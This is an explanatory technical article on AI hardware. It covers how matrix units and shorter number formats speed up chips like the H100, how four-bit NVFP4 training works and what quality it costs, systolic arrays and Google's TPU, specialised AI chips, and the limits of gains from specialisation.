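The 7.4× follows from the number of circuits and their clock speeds. The H100 has 16,896 general FP32 circuits, each of which does one multiply-and-add per clock cycle, and 528 matrix units. Each matrix unit does 512 multiply-and-adds per cycle in BF16, according to Lockwood's *peak FLOPS*. It runs at half that speed in TF32, so it does 256. Together the matrix units do 135,168 per cycle in TF32, eight times as many as the general circuits. Their clock speed is slightly lower, 1.83 GHz against 1.98 GHz, which reduces the ratio to 7.4.

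Some of the 7.4× comes from narrowing, since TF32 keeps FP32's exponent but only 10 of its 23 mantissa bits. Comparing both kinds of circuit at FP16 avoids this. The general circuits do 134 trillion FP16 operations a second in Lockwood's table and the matrix units do 989 trillion, which is again 7.4×, so both comparisons attribute the same share of the speedup to the matrix units.

The gains from matrix units and from fewer bits per number still depend on each other. In 64-bit arithmetic, the H100's matrix units reach 67 trillion operations a second and its general circuits reach 34 trillion, so the matrix units are only about twice as fast. Nvidia could presumably fit so many low-precision multipliers into the matrix units because each one is small. Matrix units of the same size built for full FP32 would do fewer multiplications.

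Speeds on the H100 also support the argument about wires. TF32 and FP16 have mantissas of the same width, and *Ten-Four* (2025), an open-source design for this kind of unit, handles both with the same 11 × 11 multiplier. Yet FP16 runs twice as fast as TF32 on the H100, and BF16, whose multiplier could be half the size of FP16's, runs no faster than FP16. Nvidia doesn't publish the internal design of its matrix units, but speed here follows the number of bits each number occupies in transit (32 for TF32), not the width of its mantissa.

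The 4× gain from shorter numbers is much less than the 16× Dally credited to them. His figure probably follows the square rule, which applies to the multiplier but not to the speed of the whole chip.

Nvidia (2022) made a similar split in comparing the H100 with its predecessor, the A100. It attributed 1.22× to more processing blocks, 2× to better matrix units in each block, 2× to FP8 and about 1.3× to clock speed, which multiply to roughly 6×. The FP8 factor assumes the A100 was using 16-bit numbers. The A100 already had a fast INT8 mode, and the H100 is only 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in that mode.

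### Epoch's 59× and its averages

The H100 is about 30 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, with 2,000 trillion operations a second compared with 67 trillion, according to a table from Epoch AI. The same page also gives the speedup as 59 times, which appears to be based on Nvidia's headline INT8 figure of 3,958 trillion. That figure includes a doubling for sparsity.

Using manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI finds that, averaged over many chips, matrix units run about 6 times as fast with TF32 as chips do with ordinary FP32, about 11 times as fast with FP16 and about 13 times as fast with INT8. Its full collection covers over 180 chips. Its 2023 study of AI hardware put these averages at 5×, 8× and 13×, with about 18× for INT4.

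INT8's average speedup over FP32 is only slightly larger than FP16's (13 times versus 11), even though INT8 is twice as fast as FP16 on the H100. One reason is that chips differ so much. In Epoch's table, INT8 is 32 times as fast as FP32 on the A100 but about 4 times as fast on Nvidia's P4 from 2016. It is 16 times as fast on AMD's MI300X, partly because that chip's FP32 circuits are unusually fast. For Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 Nvidia chip, the table lists only 160 trillion INT8 operations a second, far below the chip's 2,500 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. If that entry is right, Nvidia has largely stopped building for INT8. Averages over such different chips are a poor guide to any one of them, and dividing 13 by 11 doesn't show how much faster a chip runs with 8 bits than with 16.

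These averages also combine the gains from matrix units and shorter numbers, as Epoch warned in 2023. Epoch credits the two together with about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared. For a fixed number format, performance doubles every 2.3 years. At that rate, the H100's 4× gain from shorter numbers equals about 4.6 years of progress, and its 7.4× gain from matrix units equals about 6.6 years. A chipmaker can gain from moving to 8 bits only once, and few halvings remain below 8 bits.

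## Can AI models be trained and run on four bits or fewer?

Shorter numbers speed up a chip, but they add effective compute only if models still work well with them. Four-bit numbers now work for running large models and, with precautions, for training them. Below four bits, the evidence comes from much smaller models.

### Why rounding harms training more than inference

Quantization means rounding a model's numbers to a shorter format. For inference, engineers can quantize the weights once, test the result and keep more bits wherever quality falls. Rounding errors affect each answer but don't change the weights, so they don't build up from one query to the next.

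Training changes the weights hundreds of thousands of times, and most of the changes are far smaller than the gap between two neighboring FP4 values. Suppose a weight is 1, the next FP4 value up is 1.5, and each training step should add 0.0003. If the computer stored only the FP4 weight, it would round every sum back to 1 and the weight would never change. Developers therefore keep a master copy of each weight in FP32 and, at each step, round a copy to FP4 for the multiplications. After 834 steps the master weight passes 1.25, the midpoint, and the rounded copy becomes 1.5. This takes more memory than storing only the FP4 weights, because the master copy stays at 32 bits.

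The backward pass is harder to protect from rounding errors. It produces gradients, which give the size and direction of the change each weight needs, and many of them are tiny. Rounding to the nearest value always turns the tiny ones into zero, so the errors accumulate over a long run. The backward pass also reuses the weights, and if it rounds them differently from the forward pass, it computes gradients for a slightly different model from the one that produced the output.

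### One block in NVFP4

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVFP4, the company's four-bit format for its Blackwell chips. Each block of 16 neighbouring values shares an 8-bit scale, and a single FP32 scale for the whole matrix keeps the block scales within range.

Take a matrix whose largest value is 6, and a block in it whose largest value is 3.2:

1. The matrix-wide scale is 6 × 448 / 6 = 448, where the first 6 is the largest value in FP4 and 448 the largest in E4M3, the format of the block scales.
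2. The ideal block scale is 3.2 / 6 = 0.533, which would turn 3.2 into exactly 6.
3. Software multiplies 0.533 by 448 to get 238.9, and rounds this to the nearest E4M3 value, 240.
4. The scale actually in use is therefore 240 / 448 = 0.536. Software divides all 16 values by it and rounds each to FP4.

The table follows six of the 16 values. The last column shows the result in MXFP4, the industry-standard format, for a block with the same maximum.

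| Original | Divided by 0.536 | Stored in FP4 | NVFP4 result | MXFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 5.97 | 6 | 3.21 | 3 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| −0.6 | −1.12 | −1 | −0.54 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, so the scale of 0.533 rounds up to 1 and the block never uses the FP4 values 4 and 6. NVFP4 keeps the largest value almost exact and prevents 0.2 from rounding to zero, though it is slightly less accurate for 1.3. It uses 4.5 bits per value including the block scale, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

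Nvidia compared the formats by training a model with 8 billion parameters, mostly weights, on 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Compared with training in BF16, the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4.

### Remedies for the remaining errors

Even with a good scale, one unusually large value can make the rest of its block round badly. If 15 values are 0.1 and one is 8, the scale is 1.33 and all 15 small values round to zero. To prevent this, Nvidia applies a random Hadamard transform before rounding, which mixes the 16 values through sums and differences that spread the large one across the block. Each mixed value is then roughly 2 in size, and none rounds to zero. Software applies the transform to both inputs of the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. The two transforms cancel in the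 product, so only the rounding changes.

Stochastic rounding keeps small gradients from always being rounded to zero. In the example block, 0.1 became 0.19 after scaling, which lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5. The chip rounds it up to 0.5 with a probability of 37% and otherwise down to 0. Any single result is less accurate, but the average over many steps is right. The method helps only with gradients. When Nvidia rounded weights or activations (the values that pass between layers) this way, training a 1.2-billion-parameter model failed, probably because the larger individual errors did more harm than the bias from ordinary rounding.

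Nvidia gives each 16 × 16 tile of weights one scale factor so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights, whether the matrix is read by rows or by columns.

Some layers still need more bits. When Nvidia quantized every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix), training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and shot up. The last few layers were the most sensitive. For its main experiment, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, along with the attention calculations, which relate tokens to one another.

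Master weights also cause a small problem, because one near 1.25 can drift slightly and make its rounded copy flip between 1 and 1.5. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a fix at the chipmaker AMD on a 20-billion-parameter model. Every 200 steps, their software finds weights whose rounded copies have moved over four times as far as the master copies, and resets those master weights to their rounded values. MXFP4 training needed 20% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss without the fix, and 5% more with it. These runs simulated MXFP4 on older chips, so they tested quality but not speed.

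### What quality four-bit training loses

Nvidia's main experiment trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The loss of the NVFP4 model stayed within 1% of the other's for most of training, then widened to just over 1.5% as Nvidia lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight change, towards the end. Benchmark scores were close:

| Average score | FP8 | NVFP4 |
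|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The drop in coding is the only sizable one, and Nvidia suspects it is noise. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* gives that some support. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models three times each with the same recipe, and coding scores varied between runs by 5.6% and 6.8%, more than the 12-billion-parameter model's 4.8% drop. But their models were different and were trained on a tenth as much text.

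Agrusa and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, mainly wanted to know which techniques matter. They used a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. They trained each on up to 1 trillion tokens and compared the results with training in BF16. Their best recipe, Mosaic, replaces stochastic rounding with a method that also gives correct gradients on average but has smaller errors. It also tries two scales for many of the blocks and keeps the better one. The final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with BF16 for the dense model and less than 0.81% higher for the mixture of experts. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe, and repeated runs differed by no more than about 0.06%. Most benchmark scores changed by less than the noise.

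Even Mosaic needed some layers at higher precision. With all layers of the dense model in NVFP4, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short experiments can therefore catch recipes that fail early, but they can't show that a recipe will work in a full run.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a partial counterexample, describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 on about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. The model's design keeps its internal values normalised, which may limit the outliers that cause trouble, but no direct comparison establishes this.

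Nvidia has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a mixture of experts with 8 billion active parameters ended with a loss less than 0.6% above that of its BF16 counterpart. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the layers and several other parts at higher precision.

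| Active parameters | Tokens | Reference | Loss above reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | full FP8 run | just over 1.5% |
| 8 billion (dense, Mosaic) | 1 trillion | full BF16 run | under 1.2% |
| 3 billion (mixture, Mosaic) | 1 trillion | full BF16 run | under 0.81% |
| 8 billion (mixture) | 1 trillion | BF16 run | under 0.6% |
| 55 billion (Ultra) | 20 trillion | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% on average |

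The gap seems to shrink as models grow, but the last row rests on a weaker test. Nvidia couldn't reasonably train a 550-billion-parameter model twice, so it took copies of the model at three points in training, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss with that of the main run. The copies had already trained on at least 5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, so any lasting damage from the format would be in both the copies and the main run. Ultra's training later became unstable, but a copy continued in BF16 became unstable in the same way, so the format probably wasn't the cause.

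### Do extra parameters or extra training cancel the gain?

A model trained with fewer bits can usually recover the lost quality if it is larger or is trained on more text. Both take more compute, so the shorter format helps only if it saves more compute than they add.

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The formula treats lower precision as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters performs like one with

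N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where P is the number of bits and γ measures sensitivity to rounding. There is one such factor for the weights, one for the activations and one for the values that attention stores. If all three have γ = 4, a value picked here for illustration, a model at 16 bits keeps 95% of its effective parameters. At 8 bits it keeps 65%, and at 4 bits 25%. Going from 16 to 8 bits then takes 1.5 times as many parameters for the same quality, which is a good trade if each operation costs half as much. Going from 8 to 4 takes 2.6 times as many, which is a bad one. Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7–8 bits.

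Later recipes have done much better at 4 bits than this predicts. *Quartet* (Castro and colleagues, 2025) claims in its subtitle that native FP4 training can be optimal. Agrusa and colleagues summarise *Quartet* as finding that rounding errors in the forward pass make a model act as if it had fewer parameters, while bias in the backward pass makes it act as if it had seen less data. That explains why so much of the effort goes into keeping gradients unbiased, which avoids wasting training text.

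In Nvidia's comparison of formats, MXFP4's loss was about one percentage point higher than NVFP4's, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close the gap. If each point takes 36% more tokens, compounded, a gap of 0.4% takes about 13% more and a gap of 1.5% nearly 60% more. This estimate is rough because it comes from one model size and the extra training needed per point probably rises in longer runs.

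Training also speeds up much less than Blackwell's peak arithmetic speed, which rises fourfold or sixfold from BF16 to FP4. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a measured speedup of about 20%. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured several recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model, training for up to 160 billion tokens. The last column below applies the 36% rule to Hu's figures.

| Recipe | Thousand tokens a second per chip | Speed against BF16 | Loss above BF16 | Speed after paying for extra tokens |
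|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18.8 | 1× | | 1× |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 27.6 | 1.47× | 1.34% | 0.97× |
| The same, last four blocks in BF16 | 27.1 | 1.44× | 0.87% | 1.10× |
| MXFP4, Hu's software | 37.2 | 1.98× | 2.11% | 1.03× |

By this estimate, extra training cancels most or all of the gain. Hu ran each recipe only once, and the recipes that worsened training loss least weren't always the best on benchmarks, so the small differences in the last column mean little. But the table suggests that raw speed from four bits is a poor measure of what developers gain.

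Finishing a run at higher precision takes less compute than adding tokens. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter experiment, switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap with FP8. If the four-bit part runs 1.47 times as fast as BF16, the whole run is 1.36 times as fast. If the four-bit part runs twice as fast, the whole run is 1.7 times as fast. *Dory1.0-4B* reports training in NVFP4 to about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16 to 6 trillion, which reduces its 20% gain to about 14%. These speedups are relative to BF16, so a developer who already trains in FP8 gains less.

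### How quickly developers adopt a new format

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traces how FP16 and BF16 spread. Each was used in half of new models by about its third year and became the default within five years. In May 2025, Epoch considered FP8 training to be just emerging and projected that FP8 could be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training perhaps following.

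By 2026 some developers were ahead of that timetable. DeepSeek had already pretrained its V3 model in FP8, and Nvidia's 2025 study described FP8 training as widely adopted. Ultra went straight to NVFP4 about a year after Nvidia introduced the format. Nvidia has more reason than most to go first because it sells the chips. It has also built NVFP4 into its public training software, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes. But BF16 remained the reference in the studies by Agrusa, Hu and Wang, and the Dory team finished its run in BF16.

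Epoch's projection counts models, and Epoch could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models, because the makers of many recent high-profile ones disclose little. Epoch also found that models that adopt new formats early tend to be among the largest of their year, so the share of training compute that runs on FP8 or FP4 could be much higher than the share of models that use them. It still looks plausible that FP8 will be the most common format by number of models by 2028, unless many developers skip it and move from BF16 to four bits.

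Release formats are changing faster than training formats. Nvidia published Ultra in both BF16 and NVFP4. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that stores its expert weights, which make up most of the model, in FP4. During post-training, the tuning stage after the main run, DeepSeek rounded the weights so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. According to DeepSeek, existing chips multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, so for now the benefit is lower memory use. Future hardware could in theory be a third more efficient at this multiplication.

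### Is four bits the floor?

By November 2026, Epoch AI judged that common formats had "little or no room to shrink further", but several groups are trying to use fewer bits.

The best-known attempt is BitNet, from Microsoft researchers, which restricts every weight to −1, 0 or 1. Storing one of three values takes 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), and multiplying by such a weight needs only an addition, a subtraction or no operation. In 2025 Microsoft released a BitNet model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. It still uses 8-bit activations, and training still needs high-precision master weights, so ternary weights mainly make the finished model smaller and cheaper to run. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) goes down to one bit with k-means quantization, which groups the weights into clusters and stores a cluster number for each weight instead of a rounded value. A model like Ultra is far larger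 than a 2-billion-parameter model, and the dense model that diverged after 300 billion tokens is a reason not to assume that small results carry over.

Chips also gain less from going below four bits, because an FP4 multiplier is already small compared with the circuits that add and move numbers. Cutting weights from four bits to two would reduce the data moved for weights but not for activations, unless activations also used fewer bits.

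Other researchers use four-bit formats for more of the training computation. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends NVFP4 to attention and to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, while keeping the most sensitive attention products in BF16. Its ablations used a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens, too short a run to reveal the failures late in training that Agrusa and colleagues found. Hu also describes UE5M3, a different format for the block scales. Scales are never negative, so UE5M3 uses the sign bit as a fifth exponent bit. The wider range lets its developers train every eligible internal linear layer in FP4 without Hadamard transforms.

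Epoch's judgement therefore looks right about the number of bits, at least for training large models, but it is less complete about speed. In Hu's tests, even the fastest recipe only doubled training speed, although the chips' peak arithmetic speed rises at least fourfold at lower precision. Better software could recover some of that difference without reducing the number of bits further.

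## What does a chip gain by being built only for AI?

A general processor spends most of its energy organising work, while a chip built for AI spends a much larger share on arithmetic. On the H100, matrix units added more speed than shorter number formats did. Designers have since specialised chips much further, and some can run only one model.

### Where a general processor spends its energy

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, runs a list of simple instructions such as "add these two numbers". It fetches, decodes and schedules each instruction, reads the inputs from small on-chip stores called registers, and writes back the result. A lecture slide from IIT Guwahati uses Horowitz's 2014 figures to break down the energy of a single addition. The whole instruction takes about 70 picojoules, including 25 for fetching it and 6 for the registers, with most of the rest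 used for control. A circuit that only adds uses less than 1 picojoule.

Designers can spread that overhead by making each instruction start more arithmetic. If a 70-picojoule instruction started 128 operations, the overhead would fall to about 0.5 picojoules per operation. In Google's first TPU, one 12-byte instruction can multiply 200 lists of 256 numbers by a 256 × 256 matrix of weights, which takes 13 million multiplications.

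Moving data also takes more energy than the arithmetic, so a chip that read both inputs from memory for every multiplication would spend most of its energy on those reads, even if it had no instructions to process.

### A 2×2 multiplication on a systolic array

A systolic array avoids most of those reads. It is a grid of small multiply-and-add circuits, called cells, that pass numbers directly to their neighbours on each clock tick. Google's version loads one weight into each cell in advance. Data values then enter from the left and move right, while running totals move down.

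Suppose the data matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The four cells hold the weights in the same arrangement. The first column of data, 1 then 3, enters the top row of cells. The second column, 2 then 4, enters the bottom row one tick later, so that each product is added to the right running total.

| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
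|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The bold numbers leave the bottom of the grid as finished results, and the answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Multiplying a 2 × 2 matrix of data by a 2 × 2 matrix of weights takes eight multiplications, which have sixteen inputs in total. An array of multipliers can do this by reading only eight numbers from memory and using each one twice. The saving grows with the size of the array. A 256 × 256 array reads each data value once and uses it 256 times.

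Half the slots in the table are empty because the grid takes time to fill and drain. On a longer job, new data follows directly behind the old. In the 3 × 3 example in the University of Illinois' *Google TPU* slides, the first result of the next multiplication comes out right behind the last result in the top row.

### Google's first TPU

Google began work on the TPU after projecting in 2013 that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers took 15 months to design, build and deploy the chip, which went into service in 2015 and handled only inference.

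*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip built only for AI. Its 256 × 256 systolic array multiplies 8-bit integers at 700 MHz, which gives 92 trillion operations a second (65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million). Control circuitry takes up 2% of the die. The chip has about a dozen instructions and none of the features that CPUs use to predict what a program will need next.

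Google compared its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with two other chips in its data centres at the time, an Intel Haswell CPU and one die of Nvidia's K80, a GPU (graphics processor). The test used six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. The averages below weight each network by how much Google used it.

| | TPU against CPU | TPU against GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 29× | 15× |
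| Work per watt, whole server | 34× | 16× |
| Work per watt, without the host CPU's power | 83× | 29× |

The headline claim of 30–80 times the efficiency comes from the last row, and the upper end applies only to the comparison with the CPU. Speed gains also varied widely between networks, with the TPU 60 times as fast as the GPU on one and no faster on another.

Part of the TPU's advantage came from using shorter numbers and had little to do with its systolic array. Reid, in *In-datacenter performance analysis of a tensor processing unit*, notes that the CPU and GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers while the TPU used 8- or 16-bit integers. The comparison therefore counts this gain as part of the TPU's design. Smaller transistors don't explain the gap, because the TPU used the same 28 nm process as the K80 GPU and an older one than the CPU's 22 nm.

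The simple design also made response times more predictable. One network had to answer within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the CPU and GPU processed inputs in small batches and reached only 42% and 37% of their best throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

### GPUs take up the same idea

Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its V100 GPU in 2017. Like the TPU, a tensor core spreads the overhead of each instruction over many operations, but on a smaller scale. One V100 matrix instruction performs 128 operations. The H100 divides its matrix arithmetic among hundreds of tensor cores, whereas the first TPU had a single matrix unit of 65,536 cells.

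Small matrix units waste less time on matrices of awkward sizes. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with a 512 × 512 array and found it slightly slower than the original, which has a 256 × 256 array. A 600 × 600 matrix needs nine loads of the smaller array, which take 18 microseconds in total. It needs only four loads of the larger array, but each takes four times as long, so the total rises to 32 microseconds.

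Custom AI chips no longer have a large lead over GPUs in peak speed. The first TPU had 33 times the peak speed of a K80 die, though the TPU's figure was for a shorter number format. Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's B200 have nearly the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's Dally claims that GPUs match dedicated AI chips in efficiency as well as speed. Merritt quotes him as saying that complex instructions make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while they stay programmable. Nvidia has an interest in this claim because it makes GPUs, and *Defying Moore*, an article on AI chip design, gives reasons to doubt it. GPUs still devote area to large register files and 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need and other designs leave out.

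### How far designers can specialise

Beyond the GPU, each step gives up some flexibility:

| Kind of chip | Examples | What the designers fix | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia H100, AMD MI300X | Matrix units inside a programmable processor | Area spent on general features |
| Matrix chip | Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Most of the chip serves matrix multiplication | Speed on irregular work |
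| Memory on the die | Groq, Cerebras | Weights sit in SRAM next to the arithmetic | Capacity, and much ready-made software |
| Transformer-only | Etched's Sohu | The type of network | Any other type of network |
| Fixed weights | Taalas's HC1 | One finished model | Every other model |

Flexibility can slow a chip down even when nobody uses it, because more options mean more to set up. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) describes the time a host computer spends setting up an accelerator before each job, when neither does useful work. If setup and computation each take 1 microsecond, doubling the accelerator's arithmetic speed cuts the total only from 2 microseconds to 1.5.

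Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Etched, a start-up, announced a chip in 2024 that runs only transformers. Taalas, another start-up, builds the weights of one model into the circuitry, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Both companies claim speeds far above those of GPUs. Building a transformer-only chip is a bet that transformers will stay in use until the chip has been designed and has paid for itself. Design alone typically takes about 18 months, according to *Defying Moore*. A chip with fixed weights is useful only as long as people want that one model, and developers replace their models often.

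### Measured speed, energy and usability

Chips with memory on the die have more independent evidence. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared eight platforms on inference with Meta's Llama models. In one test they measured the time to produce each token of output from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with few simultaneous requests:

| Platform | Time per token against H100 | Memory for weights | Memory bandwidth |
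|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 49% | 64 GB | 2 TB/s |
| Groq | 30% | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s |

Fast memory matters here because a chip must read nearly all the weights to produce each token. But the table doesn't compare equal amounts of hardware. A Groq chip holds so little data that an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers needs at least 70 of them. Cerebras builds its processor from an entire wafer. By the study's figures, its peak arithmetic speed is 63 times the H100's, and it produces tokens 4.4 times as fast. Golden and colleagues tested Groq and SambaNova through online services. SambaNova's chip has slower memory than the H100 but took half the time, probably because the service spread the model over several chips.

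Per unit of silicon, the wafer did arithmetic about as fast as the H100, while Groq's chip was only 11% as fast. Specialisation in these chips mostly reduces the time spent waiting for data.

The advantage also shrinks as chips handle more requests at once. Golden and colleagues calculated the trade-off between speed and energy for a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs between 2 and 576 chips depending on the platform. Cerebras was best with few simultaneous requests, but SambaNova, AMD's MI300X, the H100 and Google's TPU v5e all became competitive with many. Groq was among the best at generating tokens only if communication between its chips took no time.

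According to manufacturers' specifications, the wafer would use 0.54 times as much power as the H100s needed to match its peak speed. But it draws 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it has to be busy at least 34% of the time to match a cluster of 32 H100s on energy per token.

Golden and colleagues report that moving a byte 161 mm across the wafer took 34,454 times less energy than sending it between H100s. However, their formula divides power by time, whereas energy is power multiplied by time. If they used it to calculate the ratio, the ratio is wrong, although data that stays on one piece of silicon should still take much less energy to move.

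The biggest drawback of AI-only chips was that they were hard to use. PyTorch, the main programming library for AI, has more than 3,000 operations, but Groq and SambaNova each support only a few hundred. Preparing a model for Groq's chips could take more than 75 minutes. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Google's TPU and Intel's Gaudi had the most mature software after GPUs.

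The eight platforms also come from different years. Gaudi was a first-generation model, the TPU v5e is a small chip for inference, and Nvidia has replaced the H100 with faster chips. So the study is good evidence about the trade-offs between designs, but it doesn't show which current chip is best.

### The accelerator wall

Specialised chips have improved enormously, but they have also gained from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), tried to separate the two. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its process, area, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement that its physical properties predicted:

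return on specialisation = total gain / gain from physical properties

A clear example is Bitcoin mining, where chips repeat one fixed calculation. Between early and late dedicated mining chips, speed per square millimetre rose by a factor of 510. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving only a factor of 1.7 for better design. The earlier switch from CPUs to dedicated chips gave a far larger improvement, but that was a one-time gain.

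They found much the same for graphics and video chips. Graphics chips produced 4–6 times as many frames a second after six years, but better transistors accounted for nearly all of that gain. The fastest video decoding chip was 64 times as fast as the oldest but used its transistors less effectively.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that the gains from specialising chips have to run out. Designers can map a calculation onto a fixed number of transistors in only so many ways, so they eventually find the good ones. The usual way to go faster is to add more parallel circuits, which takes more transistors. When transistors stop improving, specialised chips should stop improving too.

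Neural networks were an exception in 2019. Their return on specialisation had risen by up to 6× on reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. The two researchers attributed this to recent innovations in a young field, and warned on the blog Computer Architecture Today that such gains don't recur.

### What has happened to AI chips since

Nvidia's GPUs allow a rough check. The table uses Nvidia's published transistor counts and the speed of the matrix units in 16-bit arithmetic. Using 16-bit speeds excludes gains from shorter number formats.

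| Chip | Year | Trillion operations a second | Transistors | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 21 billion | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 54 billion | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 billion | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,200 | 208 billion | 10.6 |

Speed rose nearly 18× and the number of transistors rose 10×, so speed per transistor rose only 1.8×. All of the gain per transistor came with the H100, partly from a 1.3× faster clock, and the B200 was slightly slower per transistor than the H100. This looks a lot like the wall, since matrix units gave one large jump and most of the growth at a fixed number format has since come from more transistors. The B200 got its extra transistors mainly from a second large die, because its manufacturing process is close to the H100's.

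AI differs from a fixed task like Bitcoin mining in two ways. First, designers could shorten the numbers that AI chips calculate with, which counts as specialisation under Fuchs and Wentzlaff's definition. Each step doubled peak speed, but few steps remain. Second, the networks have changed. In July 2016, before transformers existed, 61% of the work on Google's TPUs used simple layered networks, 29% used LSTMs (an older design for speech and text) and 5% used image networks. A chip that ran only LSTMs would have been obsolete within a few years, but a matrix unit still works because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. If transformers remain dominant, AI will become more like a fixed task, and specialised designs will be safer to build but will run out of improvements sooner.

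*Defying Moore* questions the other half of the argument, that better transistors are worth so much. It divides a program's running time into three shares, according to whether memory bandwidth, arithmetic or delays in fetching data set the pace:

speedup = 1 / (bandwidth share / bandwidth gain + arithmetic share / arithmetic gain + delay share / delay gain)

The article divides a language model's running time into 26% limited by memory bandwidth, 64% by arithmetic and 10% by delays. Moving a large chip from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and might shorten delays by a factor of 2.6, but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. The overall speedup is then 1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6), or about 2.9×, because the time limited by memory bandwidth stays the same.

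So Fuchs and Wentzlaff may be right about peak speed even if smaller transistors speed up whole programs much less. *Defying Moore* also claims that Galileo, a specialised 12 nm design, could outperform both the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100. Galileo exists only as a model, but the formula has been tested on real chips. For the step from the V100 to the A100, it predicted a 2.3× speedup for a language model, and the measured speedup was 2.1×. For a recommendation system, it predicted 1.8×, and the measured speedup was 1.2×.

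## Why do AI companies commission their own chips?

A company that commissions its own AI chip can lower its computing costs in two ways. The chip may do more work per transistor, because its designers left out features that AI doesn't need. The company also stops paying Nvidia's selling price, which would save money even if its chip were no better than Nvidia's. Current estimates suggest that most of the saving comes from not paying Nvidia's price.

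### What a chip costs to make and to buy

A chip's gross margin is the share of its price left after the cost of producing it. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That figure covers the whole company, including networking equipment and gaming chips, so the margin on its AI chips could differ somewhat.

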